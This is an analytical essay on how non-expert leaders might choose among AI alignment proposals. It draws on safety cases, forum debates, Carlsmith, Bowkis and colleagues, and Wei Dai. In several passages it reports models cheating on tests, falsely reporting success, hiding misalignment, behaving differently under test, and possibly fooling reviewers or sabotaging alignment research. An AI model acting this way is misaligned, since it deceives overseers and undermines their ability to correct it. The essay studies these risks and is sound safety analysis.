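# How leaders who cannot judge alignment research would choose an alignment solution, and how the choice could go wrong

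## What has to be chosen, who chooses, and why they cannot check it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Engineers train a modern AI model on data and reward it for good answers, rather than writing out rules for its behaviour, and what it learns can differ from what they wanted. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from models of that spring. On coding tasks that had no solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Failures like these are fairly easy to catch, but many researchers fear that a much more capable system could have the wrong aims, hide them, and do catastrophic harm before anyone could stop it.

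An alignment proposal is a method for making an advanced AI system reliably act as intended, together with the case that it works. A proposal is correct if it would work on its target system, whether or not anyone recognises this. Even a correct proposal does no good until someone with authority adopts it. That decision-maker might be a chief executive, a board, a minister or a regulator, and usually cannot tell a correct proposal from a wrong one.

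The most ambitious proposals would end in a mathematical proof. Jan Leike's *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022) sketches four parts of such a solution: a theory that defines alignment precisely enough for a computer to check, a fair process for finding out what people value, training techniques that yield a fully aligned system, and tools for proving that a particular system meets the definition. Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, estimated that for a model with 175 billion parameters the theorem alone would take up at least 175 gigabytes.

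No developer has anything of the kind. Developers can write something closer to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It describes how the developer trained the model, which tests the model passed and what monitoring is in place, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, with full safety cases as the eventual goal. The people who rule on such documents often could not have written them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for instance, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards and the company's leadership approved or rejected them.

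### The chain from discovery to use

Five things have to happen before a correct proposal protects anyone. Somebody has to come up with it. It has to reach a decision-maker, which an idea in an obscure forum post may never do. The decision-maker has to recognise it as correct, or at least rank it above its rivals, and then adopt it despite any delay or expense. Finally, engineers have to implement it faithfully, since a company can keep a method's name while dropping the expensive part that made it work. The whole chain can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If each step has an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chain succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

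Most alignment research is about the first step. The selection problem, in the middle of the chain, is how to get decision-makers who cannot judge correctness themselves to adopt a correct proposal over wrong ones. They have to go by a proposal's appeal, which is how good it looks to them for any reason, including clarity, low cost, its author's prestige or actual correctness. How often appeal leads them to a correct proposal depends partly on the base rate, the share of available proposals that are correct. A decision-maker who finds nothing convincing can keep looking or wait, but the search ends with false acceptance, which is adopting a wrong proposal in the belief that it is correct.

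A post on the forum LessWrong, *fake alignment solutions*, describes an extreme case in which leading researchers study a proposal for a long time and find no flaw. They try it on a weak AI, which immediately stops deceiving its supervisors. The proposal is still wrong, and it fails when someone applies it to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The post estimates that there are dozens of such fakes for every real solution, and one reply fairly asked how anybody could estimate the frequency of flaws that nobody can notice. Another reply argued that failing to see how a plan breaks isn't enough, and that a proposal should come with a positive case that it works and a further case that a missed error would be recoverable. That is a better standard, but a decision-maker would still need a way to tell whether a proposal meets it.

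### Why the judging is hard

A minister who approves a bridge is usually not a structural engineer, but this rarely matters. Design codes set out the loads a bridge must carry, independent engineers can redo the calculations, and crews can park heavy lorries on the finished span before the public drives over it. When a bridge does fail, everybody can see it. The design of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had satisfied competent people, but the bridge fell in a moderate wind in November 1940, four months after opening. Engineers afterwards made wind-tunnel tests a normal part of designing long suspension bridges. So a minister today relies on a long record of failures and the standards engineers wrote in response. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

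Alignment is hard to measure because the question is whether a system would behave well if it had the power to do serious damage, and nobody can safely give it that power to find out. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, list honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much a good result implies about how the system would behave with that power. This is a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success, and competent reviewers may disagree. There is also dispute over whether judging such work is easier than producing it.

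Adding the evidence up is a fuzzy task too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aim. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each paper's method has a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is below one in a thousand. Now suppose that all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being false, and that every method fails if it is. The chance that all ten miss the scheming model rises to just over 10%, about a hundred times higher. Each paper may be sound on its own. The mistake is to count them as ten independent pieces of evidence in the summary, which is the part that a chief executive reads.

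Results from weaker systems may also not hold for stronger ones. Leike (2026), by then at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's models had improved greatly during 2025. One kind of misbehaviour, in which a model acting as an agent turns against the people it works for, almost disappeared after fairly simple changes to training. But Leike described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models did. His colleague Evan Hubinger (2025) similarly argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that researchers had been able to correct the misaligned models they had encountered because those models were bad at hiding their misalignment. When a system does things too complex for people to follow, researchers can't check a transcript to get a right answer to work from.

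Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, found that models had become more likely to tell the two apart, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. But Leike reports that when his team removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better behaved. His best guess was therefore that test awareness explained little of the year's progress. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one model, and people could still inspect that model's behaviour.

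Other fields have recovered from bad judgement by correcting their mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to argue that science progresses mainly because later work exposes earlier errors, and that alignment cannot count on the same process. An over-optimistic safety assessment may lead a company to deploy a misaligned system, and the company may discover the error only when the system causes harm. This argument seems right for the worst failures but less so for ordinary ones, such as cheating on coding tasks, which developers do find and reduce from one model to the next.

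Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, doubt that decision-makers will by default study a safety case until they understand it. A good safety case used to be evidence that at least its writers understood the system. Now that release schedules are short and AI tools can draft coherent documents, they argue, a safety case may exist without anyone understanding the system. They propose that the decision-maker make a personal statement, claiming to understand enough for the decision and recording what he or she has not grasped. Assessors would then test whether the decision-maker can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the safety argument. Barrett and colleagues have worked through the method on paper, for a fictional robotics company among other cases, but have not yet tried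 the tests on real decision-makers, so it is unknown how many executives would pass or whether those who passed would choose better.

### Three causes of a bad choice

A leader may adopt a wrong proposal because he cannot tell that it is wrong, because he does not care, or because he will not accept the expense or delay of the right one. We can separate these causes by imagining that a perfectly reliable adviser tells him which proposal is correct. If he then chooses it, his only problem was ignorance. If he is indifferent to the advice, he does not care about the danger. If he agrees with the adviser but picks something cheaper or faster, he is unwilling to accept what the correct proposal requires.

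The selection problem is about ignorance, but in practice ignorance combines with other causes of bad choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how the pace of development creates pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. A leader under that pressure who cannot tell two proposals apart has a reason to believe in the one that causes no delay, and may believe in it sincerely. Ignorance also gives an excuse to people who do not care about the risk, since they can always find some expert to cite. Willingness to spend money on safety may also matter a great deal, apart from any question of judgement. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that political will for international coordination, with heavy investment in safety, could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, and that the risk depends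 strongly on how hard people try. If Greenblatt is right, better judgement would achieve little in leaders who won't spend anything.

Leaders' inability to judge the research is also a separate problem from disagreement among specialists. A leader would have no independent way of knowing that the specialists were right even if they all agreed, and giving every leader a doctorate in the subject would not end the specialists' disagreements. Leike and Hubinger, for example, worked at the same company, had access to the same models and agreed that the hard part of alignment was unsolved. Leike stressed that people need only build an AI researcher as good as themselves and trustworthy enough to do the rest. Hubinger supported that plan, but stressed that people would probably still have to work on the hard problems themselves, and might run out of time if they left everything to the end.

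Some of the disagreement is over what "alignment" means. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three uses of "AI alignment". It can mean that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, or that it does not pursue aims of its own in ways that could end in a takeover. The same measure can count as progress in one sense and a setback in another. Training a model to make fewer factual errors helps with reliability and misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. A minister who asks three experts whether a proposal "aligns" a model could get three different answers, all correct, and conclude that the experts are guessing. The problem of choosing an alignment solution mostly concerns takeover, where a wrong choice is hardest to reverse.

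### The objection that there is no single solution

Many people who think about alignment reject the idea that it is a puzzle with an answer that somebody finds and everybody else then adopts, though the discussion so far may seem to assume this. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares alignment to a marriage or a national economy, which people have to maintain and never finish. Even among those who do speak of a solution, it is unclear what would count as one, as *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* acknowledges before offering its own definition.

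Großmann (2026) argues in *AI alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient* that alignment has no fixed target, because human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself. Even with a fixed target, a general guarantee would be impossible. Großmann cites a result that deciding whether a simple neural network has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, which means that every known method can become impractically slow as the network grows. For more powerful designs the question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it in all cases. Well-behaved systems can also do harm together, through competition and feedback in the society around them. Großmann concludes that safety is a continuing task, in which alignment is one form of risk control among others.

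The mathematical results are weaker than they sound, because they concern the worst case. Großmann acknowledges this and accepts that developers can meet narrow aims under restricted conditions. One commenter on the forum post also reasonably replied to the marriage comparison that if someone built a system that was good at maintaining alignment indefinitely, it would be natural to call that system the solution. Still, the objection describes current practice well. Leike's 2022 essay described two paths, one to a once-and-for-all solution and another on which alignment research merely stays ahead of each new generation of AI. He expected researchers to follow the second unless they discovered the first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise sets out separate protections for research, for use inside the company and for release to the public.

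If the objection is right, decision-makers face the selection problem repeatedly. They must choose a training method for each new generation of models, accept or reject a safety case at each stage, and decide when an old method no longer suffices. If each choice has an independent 5% chance of false acceptance, ten choices have about a 40% chance of at least one. Repetition helps when mistakes are discovered and do limited damage, because a board can then learn which advisers and tests to trust. It helps much less under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, in which each generation of AI agents does the research to align the next. Under that plan, a misaligned system that passes one check then helps produce the evidence for the next check.

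## Arguments over whether a correct proposal can be recognised

Leike's plan to build an AI researcher that would do much of the remaining alignment work goes back to *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). The plan depends on people recognising the system's good ideas. Leike thought they often could, because he found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one. A future model might suggest a hundred ideas, or a million, and people would pick the best.

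Leike added that if nobody can tell a good proposal from a bad one, even with AI assistance, then good proposals from humans will also struggle to win adoption. In the LessWrong discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter expected instead that it would be too easy to convince people that some proposal was worth implementing, because they so readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. Both problems could occur, since a decision-maker who cannot judge proposals may reject the correct one and later accept a wrong one.

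### Counting the convincing documents

Critics of the plan objected that a search for proposals that look good to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. One critic argued that, of all possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals, almost all are wrong. On this argument, correctness is a further complicated requirement, and in so large a space each such requirement exponentially reduces the number of documents that qualify.

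Another comment gave purely illustrative numbers. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A promising proposal picked at random would then have about a one in 10³⁰ chance of being correct. A follow-up guessed that 2²⁵⁰ documents would persuade Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, after a day's thought, and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. The longer review improves the odds, but still only about one in 10¹⁵ of the persuasive documents would be correct. If that guess is anywhere near right, very few people, and possibly nobody, could verify a full solution by reading it.

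A defender of Leike's plan replied that the argument applies just as well to human researchers. By that argument, anyone who tried to write something that looked like good alignment work would almost always produce something persuasive and wrong. The defender called this "kind of true and kind of not true".

The counting argument is only partly true, as bridges show. Most of the drawings that would convince a layperson are presumably of bridges that would fall down. But engineers calculate loads instead of picking a convincing drawing at random, so their designs come from a tiny and much safer part of the set. The counting argument therefore gives the right odds only for a search that selects purely for how convincing a document looks. A search that also selects for correctness can do far better. With the numbers above, though, it would have to favour correct documents over wrong ones by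 a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰ just to reach even odds, and selecting harder for looks cannot supply that factor.

The critics replied that a human author knows how he arrived at his proposal and can often show others his reasoning, and that a person finds it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI, they argued, might think so differently from people that it would find it easier to make up a human-looking train of thought than to follow one. By this stage the two sides were arguing about whether people could trust the process that wrote the documents, and no longer really about how many documents there were.

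The defender also thought that fooling the reader is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but that doing the work properly soon becomes easier in a long review, with well-informed critics pointing out holes. The defender presented this as an intuition and allowed that it depends on the kind of work. It makes sense where a flaw leaves traces, because a deceiver has to cover up each one without creating new contradictions. A long review gives no protection against a mistake that all the critics share with the author.

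The risk that reviewers will see a fake solution none of them can fault depends on how people search for solutions. An honest researcher would produce one only by bad luck, but improving a system's proposals until reviewers approve them could lead directly to one. Several commenters thought human proposals were much safer because human mistakes are mostly honest.

That is less reassuring to chief executives than to fellow researchers, because the proposals that reach them have already competed successfully for attention, funding and internal support. This competition favours proposals that look good, even if each author was honest.

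### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Leike replied in the same discussion that wrongly accepting a proposal matters much more than wrongly rejecting one, because more computing can make up for wrong rejections but not for putting a wrong proposal into use. If reviewers approve only one correct proposal in a hundred but never approve a wrong one, an AI system that can produce correct proposals has to produce about a hundred of them before one is approved, which is wasteful but safe.

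This argument is correct but incomplete, because generating more candidates also gives reviewers more chances to be fooled. If they look at a million proposals, nearly all of them wrong, and mistakenly approve one wrong proposal in 100,000, they will approve about ten wrong ones. Rejecting good proposals is also practical only for someone who has time to wait. A company that expects a competitor to overtake it next month may be unwilling to reject ninety-nine good proposals for the sake of safety.

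Leike thought it unlikely that unaided people could avoid ever accepting a wrong proposal, though he did not rule it out for the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. The weaker claim is more plausible, but it is not enough for a decision-maker, because someone can be much better at evaluating proposals than at generating them and still approve wrong ones quite often.

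### What makes judging easier in some fields

Nobody in the exchange disputed that the difference in difficulty between judging work and producing it varies by field. A mathematician may spend years finding a proof that a colleague can check in a week. The defender placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with some strands of research much easier to judge than others. A critic thought that judging is easy in the parts of mathematics, physics and computer science where researchers already have robust formulations of the concepts they care about, and that alignment has no such formulations yet. The defender answered that robust formulations are also easier to recognise than to find.

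The history of computer science partly supports the defender. In the 1930s the logician Alonzo Church proposed a precise definition of what a step-by-step procedure can compute, and Kurt Gödel found it thoroughly unsatisfactory. A couple of years later Alan Turing gave a definition based on a simple imaginary machine, and this one convinced Gödel, so he did recognise a good formulation that he had not found himself. But Church's definition turned out to be equivalent to Turing's, so one of the best judges alive had at first rejected a correct answer.

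Another critic brought up the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Cryptographers widely consider AES secure, though nobody has proved that it is. The critic guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning to recognise a good cipher, mostly by discovering the attacks a cipher has to resist. The defender still insisted that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and that many of the well-known failures in cryptography involved fairly obvious gaps.

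The two sides seem to have been considering different kinds of work. Once a field knows what to look for, judging one more design takes little effort, as the defender said. But learning what to look for can be most of the work, and alignment researchers are still doing that part. The critic also asked how reviewers who keep searching for hidden flaws would know when it was safe to stop and switch the system on. Cryptographers can leave that question open because they can replace a broken cipher.

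### Why phones work although no chief executive can design one

Company leaders constantly rely on work they could not do themselves. No chief executive or single engineer could design every part of a modern phone, yet phones work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that it is much easier to choose the smartphone you prefer than to build one. If delegation works well elsewhere, perhaps a leader who cannot judge alignment research can simply hire people who can.

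Phone makers, however, get a lot of feedback. A buyer can make a call, take a photograph and see how long the battery lasts. Engineers can drop a thousand phones and count the cracked screens. Many components are standard products with known failure rates. Customers find the faults that these checks miss.

In August 2016 Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7, and within weeks some of the batteries caught fire. Samsung recalled the phones and sent out replacements with batteries from a different supplier, but some of those caught fire too. In October the company discontinued the model. Its leaders had twice accepted an unsafe phone, and both times they found out quickly. The mistake cost billions of dollars, but Samsung stayed in business and kept making phones.

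Alignment researchers have similar feedback on failures that show up in ordinary use, such as faked test results, and the outsourcing argument is good for these. It fails for predicting how a system would behave if it had the power to do serious harm, because a system waiting for that opportunity could satisfy its customers until it got one.

Delegation can also work without a visible result if experts check each other's work. Patients easily mistake a placebo for a cure, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work. Delegation works less well without tests or independent experts. A small firm that orders custom software often gets a slow program full of bugs. The owner can see that it is slow, but he could not have told beforehand which programmer was competent. Leaders choosing an alignment proposal can consult experts, but those experts disagree about which research is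 good.

One reply is that AI engineers would put an alignment method into practice, and they regularly adopt ideas from other people's papers. They are better judges than a minister, and they can find out what the method costs and whether it reduces the misbehaviour they already know about. But they too would have to infer how it would work on a much more capable system, and they can't learn from their daily work how good they are at that kind of inference.

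### Which kinds of research people judge well

How well people can judge alignment research depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" domains, there is a clear quantity to improve. In normal science, people run experiments, argue about what the results mean and run more to test their interpretations. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue.

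Some alignment work fits the first description. *Alignment is not solved* describes how Anthropic has an AI agent try to provoke a model into misbehaving and a separate AI judge the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect, but the best measure of alignment to date. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) wants to make the search for hidden misalignment similarly measurable. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment, arguing that great science comes from new ways of thinking that nobody can compare numerically with the old ones.

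Decision-makers will naturally like a number because it is the one kind of evidence anybody can read, but it can be hard to know what the number leaves out. A good auditing score, for example, means that a model rarely misbehaved in the situations the auditing agent tried, as far as the judging AI could tell.

Carlsmith thinks much of the rest of alignment research looks like normal science. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, which he attributes largely to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. So he is fairly optimistic about judging this part of alignment, even though it involves questions such as whether an experiment was worth doing, which are harder to answer than whether a number went up.

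Carlsmith is much less confident about conceptual research. He counts a question as conceptual if no test will be available before people need the answer. His main examples outside alignment are philosophy, futurism and certain political debates. People in these fields argue and reach a view, but they never see the answer. They have made some progress, but their disagreements are widespread and persistent. In alignment, conceptual work includes describing how things might go wrong, proposing methods that nobody can test yet and devising overall strategies. What counts as conceptual changes over time, and researchers can now run experiments on some ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical.

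A decision-maker has to answer this kind of question. Carlsmith points out that a safety case is at least partly a conceptual project, because somebody has to combine different sorts of evidence into one estimate of risk. Even if every experiment in it is good normal science, the conclusion is still of the kind that people judge badly.

Carlsmith thinks AI could make this easier. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI researchers as good as the top human experts without major conceptual advances. Those AI researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual work. But people would have to decide whether to trust the AI researchers before those experiments had improved the evaluation methods.

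### Judging the work or judging how it came about

Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Suppose some professors have written a textbook on string theory, and you want to know whether it is accurate. You can check the equations, or you can find out how the professors wrote it and how reliable their earlier work has been. Most real evaluation combines the two.

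This distinction helps to explain why colleagues can trust each other's research more than the counting argument would imply. They usually have good evidence that a researcher is trying to get things right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, because people would have to work out how its behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't. They could study this by experiment or by examining the system's internal workings, although a scheming system might interfere with the evidence.

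Checking the output also has limits, even with help. Carlsmith imagines a giant team of ordinary online workers trying to evaluate a new piece of string theory. They seem unlikely to succeed, even if they split the job into small tasks and listen to AI systems debate the relevant points. Human string theorists might have the same trouble evaluating work by an AI far better at string theory than they are.

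A leader who cannot follow the research at all has to rely mainly on the process. Good evidence about the process can rule out sabotage and salesmanship, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a careful and sincere expert can easily be wrong about a problem nobody has solved before.

### How sound research could add up to a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. They argue that the difficulty extends to the overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent.

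Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a plan could produce an assessment that is convincing and badly wrong, even if every agent does roughly what its trainers rewarded. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The agents could sabotage the research, or nobody could find a solution, though in that case the people in charge would at least know.

The argument begins with fuzzy tasks, which are hard to specify. Some cause no trouble, such as recognising a picture of a bus, which people do easily. Others are dangerous because human judgement on them is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues call these hard to supervise. Deciding what a test result implies about a future system is an example. Work that looks routine also contains smaller judgements of this kind. An agent that tests models automatically has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to interpret a transcript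 and how to present the results.

Training agents on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. This is the critics' 2022 objection, with an added explanation of how agents could fool reviewers without intending to.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", so the model can see what it is being tested for. Few human researchers would do that, so a reviewer might not think to check. The agents would also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully. Eventually they would invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one measure would affect all the work that relied on it.

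Shared assumptions can be a problem even if each paper is sound. A reviewer may notice that ten papers rest on one theory, but some dependence is harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they matched as a third result, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. A reviewer who compared papers only in pairs would miss this kind of dependence.

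The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at the same time.

Breaking the assessment into smaller questions would help, but probably not enough. Some of those questions would still need difficult judgements, such as how far results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to a normal one. Someone would then have to combine the answers, accounting correctly for how they are correlated, and according to Bowkis and colleagues no existing method of scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems, does this satisfactorily. The developer could instead ask an agent to select the few most important papers. That would make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's selection.

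It is unclear how likely all this is. Today's models already produce false mathematical proofs that look convincing, but the claim that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research is a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test the oversight methods that might prevent this. One is to give non-experts a task that is hard for them but that experts can mark. Another is to have agents work on completed research projects whose results came out too late to be in the agents' training data.

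There are also reasons to be less worried. Most of the small judgements in a research project probably matter little, and people will presumably keep checking the important results for some time, so they may notice shared errors. *Alignment is not solved* suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. This should catch accidental errors, but it is less useful against the errors that concern Bowkis and colleagues, since copies of one model are likely to repeat a mistake that comes from their training. Leike also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though it focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025.

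### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can avoid much of this judging by writing a proof in a formal language and giving it to a proof assistant, a program that checks every step against the rules of logic. Readers still have to trust the program and understand what the theorem states, but they do not have to trust the referees or the author, whether that is a person or an AI.

The Kepler conjecture is a good example of the difference formal verification makes. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. A panel of referees studied it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to put the whole proof into a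 form that proof assistants could verify. Anyone can now rerun that check, so confidence in the proof no longer depends on how much the referees could check themselves.

A proof like this would be ideal for a leader who cannot judge alignment research, if it proved the right thing. Mathematicians agree on what the Kepler conjecture means, but in security it is often much harder to work out what to prove. In WPA2, long the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks, a device and a router exchange messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved this exchange secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick a device into reinstalling a key already in use, and could then decrypt some of its traffic. The attack did not contradict the proof, which established that the key stayed secret but did not model when a device should install it.

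An alignment theorem would need a definition of acceptable behaviour that covers a system more capable than its designers, and assumptions about the system's hardware and the situations it will meet. A commenter in the 2022 discussion objected to formal methods on the grounds that formalising an argument is very difficult, and that people still have to reason informally to decide whether the formal concepts match what they care about. The defender replied that a good objection to a formal definition is easier to recognise than to invent.

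If the defender is right, proof would still be a great help. Reviewers could judge one definition and a list of assumptions instead of thousands of pages of research. These might be short enough for many independent critics to attack for months. But whether the definition captures what people want is a conceptual question in Carlsmith's sense, and the proof assistant would accept a valid proof even if it proved the wrong theorem.

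## Arguments over what leaders act on when they cannot judge

Leaders who cannot check whether a proposal is correct may instead rely on the safety problems they can see. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptocurrency, argued that this could make some successful safety research harmful.

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy a system, or let others deploy it, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, and leaders may well deploy a system that still has it. The timing of deployment therefore depends on the legible problems, and solving them sooner brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible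 problems has low or even negative value, much like research that makes AI more powerful, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Suppose, for example, that researchers need five years to solve a visible problem and eight to solve a hidden one. If leaders deploy as soon as the visible problem is solved, they will deploy three years too early. If extra funding cuts the work on the visible problem to three years, they will deploy five years too early. But if someone gets them to understand the hidden problem, they will wait eight years.

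Dai's examples of legible problems include a model that says it wants to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build weapons. He was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems because most readers would fail to understand them or dismiss them. After many requests he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which includes the possibility of influencing universes much larger than our own, a subject remote from a minister's concerns. Elsewhere he has given examples closer to those concerns. Treating AI systems well may depend on understanding consciousness, and defending people against manipulation by AI may depend on philosophical work that takes decades.

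Legibility also depends on the audience. Many alignment researchers easily understand the worry that a system might behave well only until it has enough power, but a chief executive may not. Suppose the executive has to choose between two proposals. One stops the company's model from cheating on coding tasks, and its sponsors have a chart showing the improvement. The other makes a future model less likely to turn on its operators once it could succeed, but its sponsors have no such chart because today's model behaves the same with or without it. The executive will probably choose the first and may believe that the company has dealt with alignment.

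A visible fix can also make a hidden problem worse. The first commenter on Dai's post worried about this more than about false confidence, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This training may reward the model for hiding its misbehaviour. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that regularly tells its operators it will betray them when it matures. The company blames alarmist writing in the training data and trains the AI to stop saying so. Nobody has observed this exact case, but it shows how a fix that looks good to executives could remove the evidence they most need.

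### Whether leaders wait for the problems they can see

Several commenters rejected Dai's premise that leaders hold a system back while they can see an open problem. One of them called this premise the halt assumption. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. The Pentagon gave contracts of the same size to three other AI companies, so it may not have considered the incident, but that would not support the halt assumption either. Another commenter thought that people with certain incentives can fail to notice even obvious problems.

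The assumption is partly true. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users absurdly. But the company acted only after releasing the update, and this may be the usual pattern for problems that look minor. One participant in the discussion suggested that current releases aren't very dangerous. If so, leaders' behaviour so far is little evidence of what they would do with a system they believed could kill people.

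Dai replied that anyone who doubts the assumption can replace "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to hold up deployment", and the argument then works for those problems. This is right, but it makes the argument much narrower. If, in the example above, competition will force deployment in the fourth year whatever happens, solving the visible problem in three years instead of five loses no time and makes the system safer. The discussion included a real case. Dai had felt bad on hearing that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, because he wanted philosophers to work on illegible problems. A critic answered that Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to delay a model because of a mediocre model spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. If Carlsmith improved the spec, dangerous AI would arrive no sooner.

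The consequence for choosing between proposals does not depend on the halt assumption, because even leaders who never delay anything decide which safety work to fund. They are likely to fund work on problems they notice.

Paul Christiano, in an argument that Dai restates, defended work on visible problems because researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai would dispute how promising the existing approaches are, and would ask whether working on even less legible problems might be safer and more valuable. The critic who defended Carlsmith went further than Christiano and argued that the best time to work on a catastrophic risk is when it has become visible, shortly before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers can then run experiments on it.

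The stepping-stone argument seems good as advice to researchers, who know that their work is unfinished, but a leader may not know this. If the first stage of a research programme makes the current model behave well, he has little reason of his own to fund the second. The argument for waiting also depends on the problem becoming visible early enough for someone to solve it and for leaders to adopt the solution.

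A simpler objection to trying to make leaders understand is that they may understand and go ahead anyway. One commenter expected competitive pressure to lead companies to deploy a system even after a clear demonstration that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Another thought that alignment is already legible and that elites ignore it because not building the system is too expensive. Musk has at least talked as if he would accept a lot of risk. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that he thought AI would most likely be good for mankind, but wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. This one remark is weak evidence of what he would decide.

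A leader's risk tolerance limits what a better understanding of the risk can achieve. If he is willing to accept a 20% risk, persuading him that the risk is 15% rather than 5% will not stop him. But it could still change which proposal he chooses. If two proposals cost the same and take equally long, even a reckless leader should prefer the one that leaves less risk, provided he can tell which one it is.

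The argument over motives continued under Dai's list of problems. One critic said that companies wouldn't take a solution to the deepest ethical problems even if someone gave it to them, because the market would punish them for using it. Another person replied that the heads of the leading companies would certainly take a solution to loss of control, since they would otherwise die along with everyone else. Dai was unsure how much bad decisions come from mistakes and how much from conflicting interests. He agreed that markets are a problem, and thought that international agreements or regulation would have to override them.

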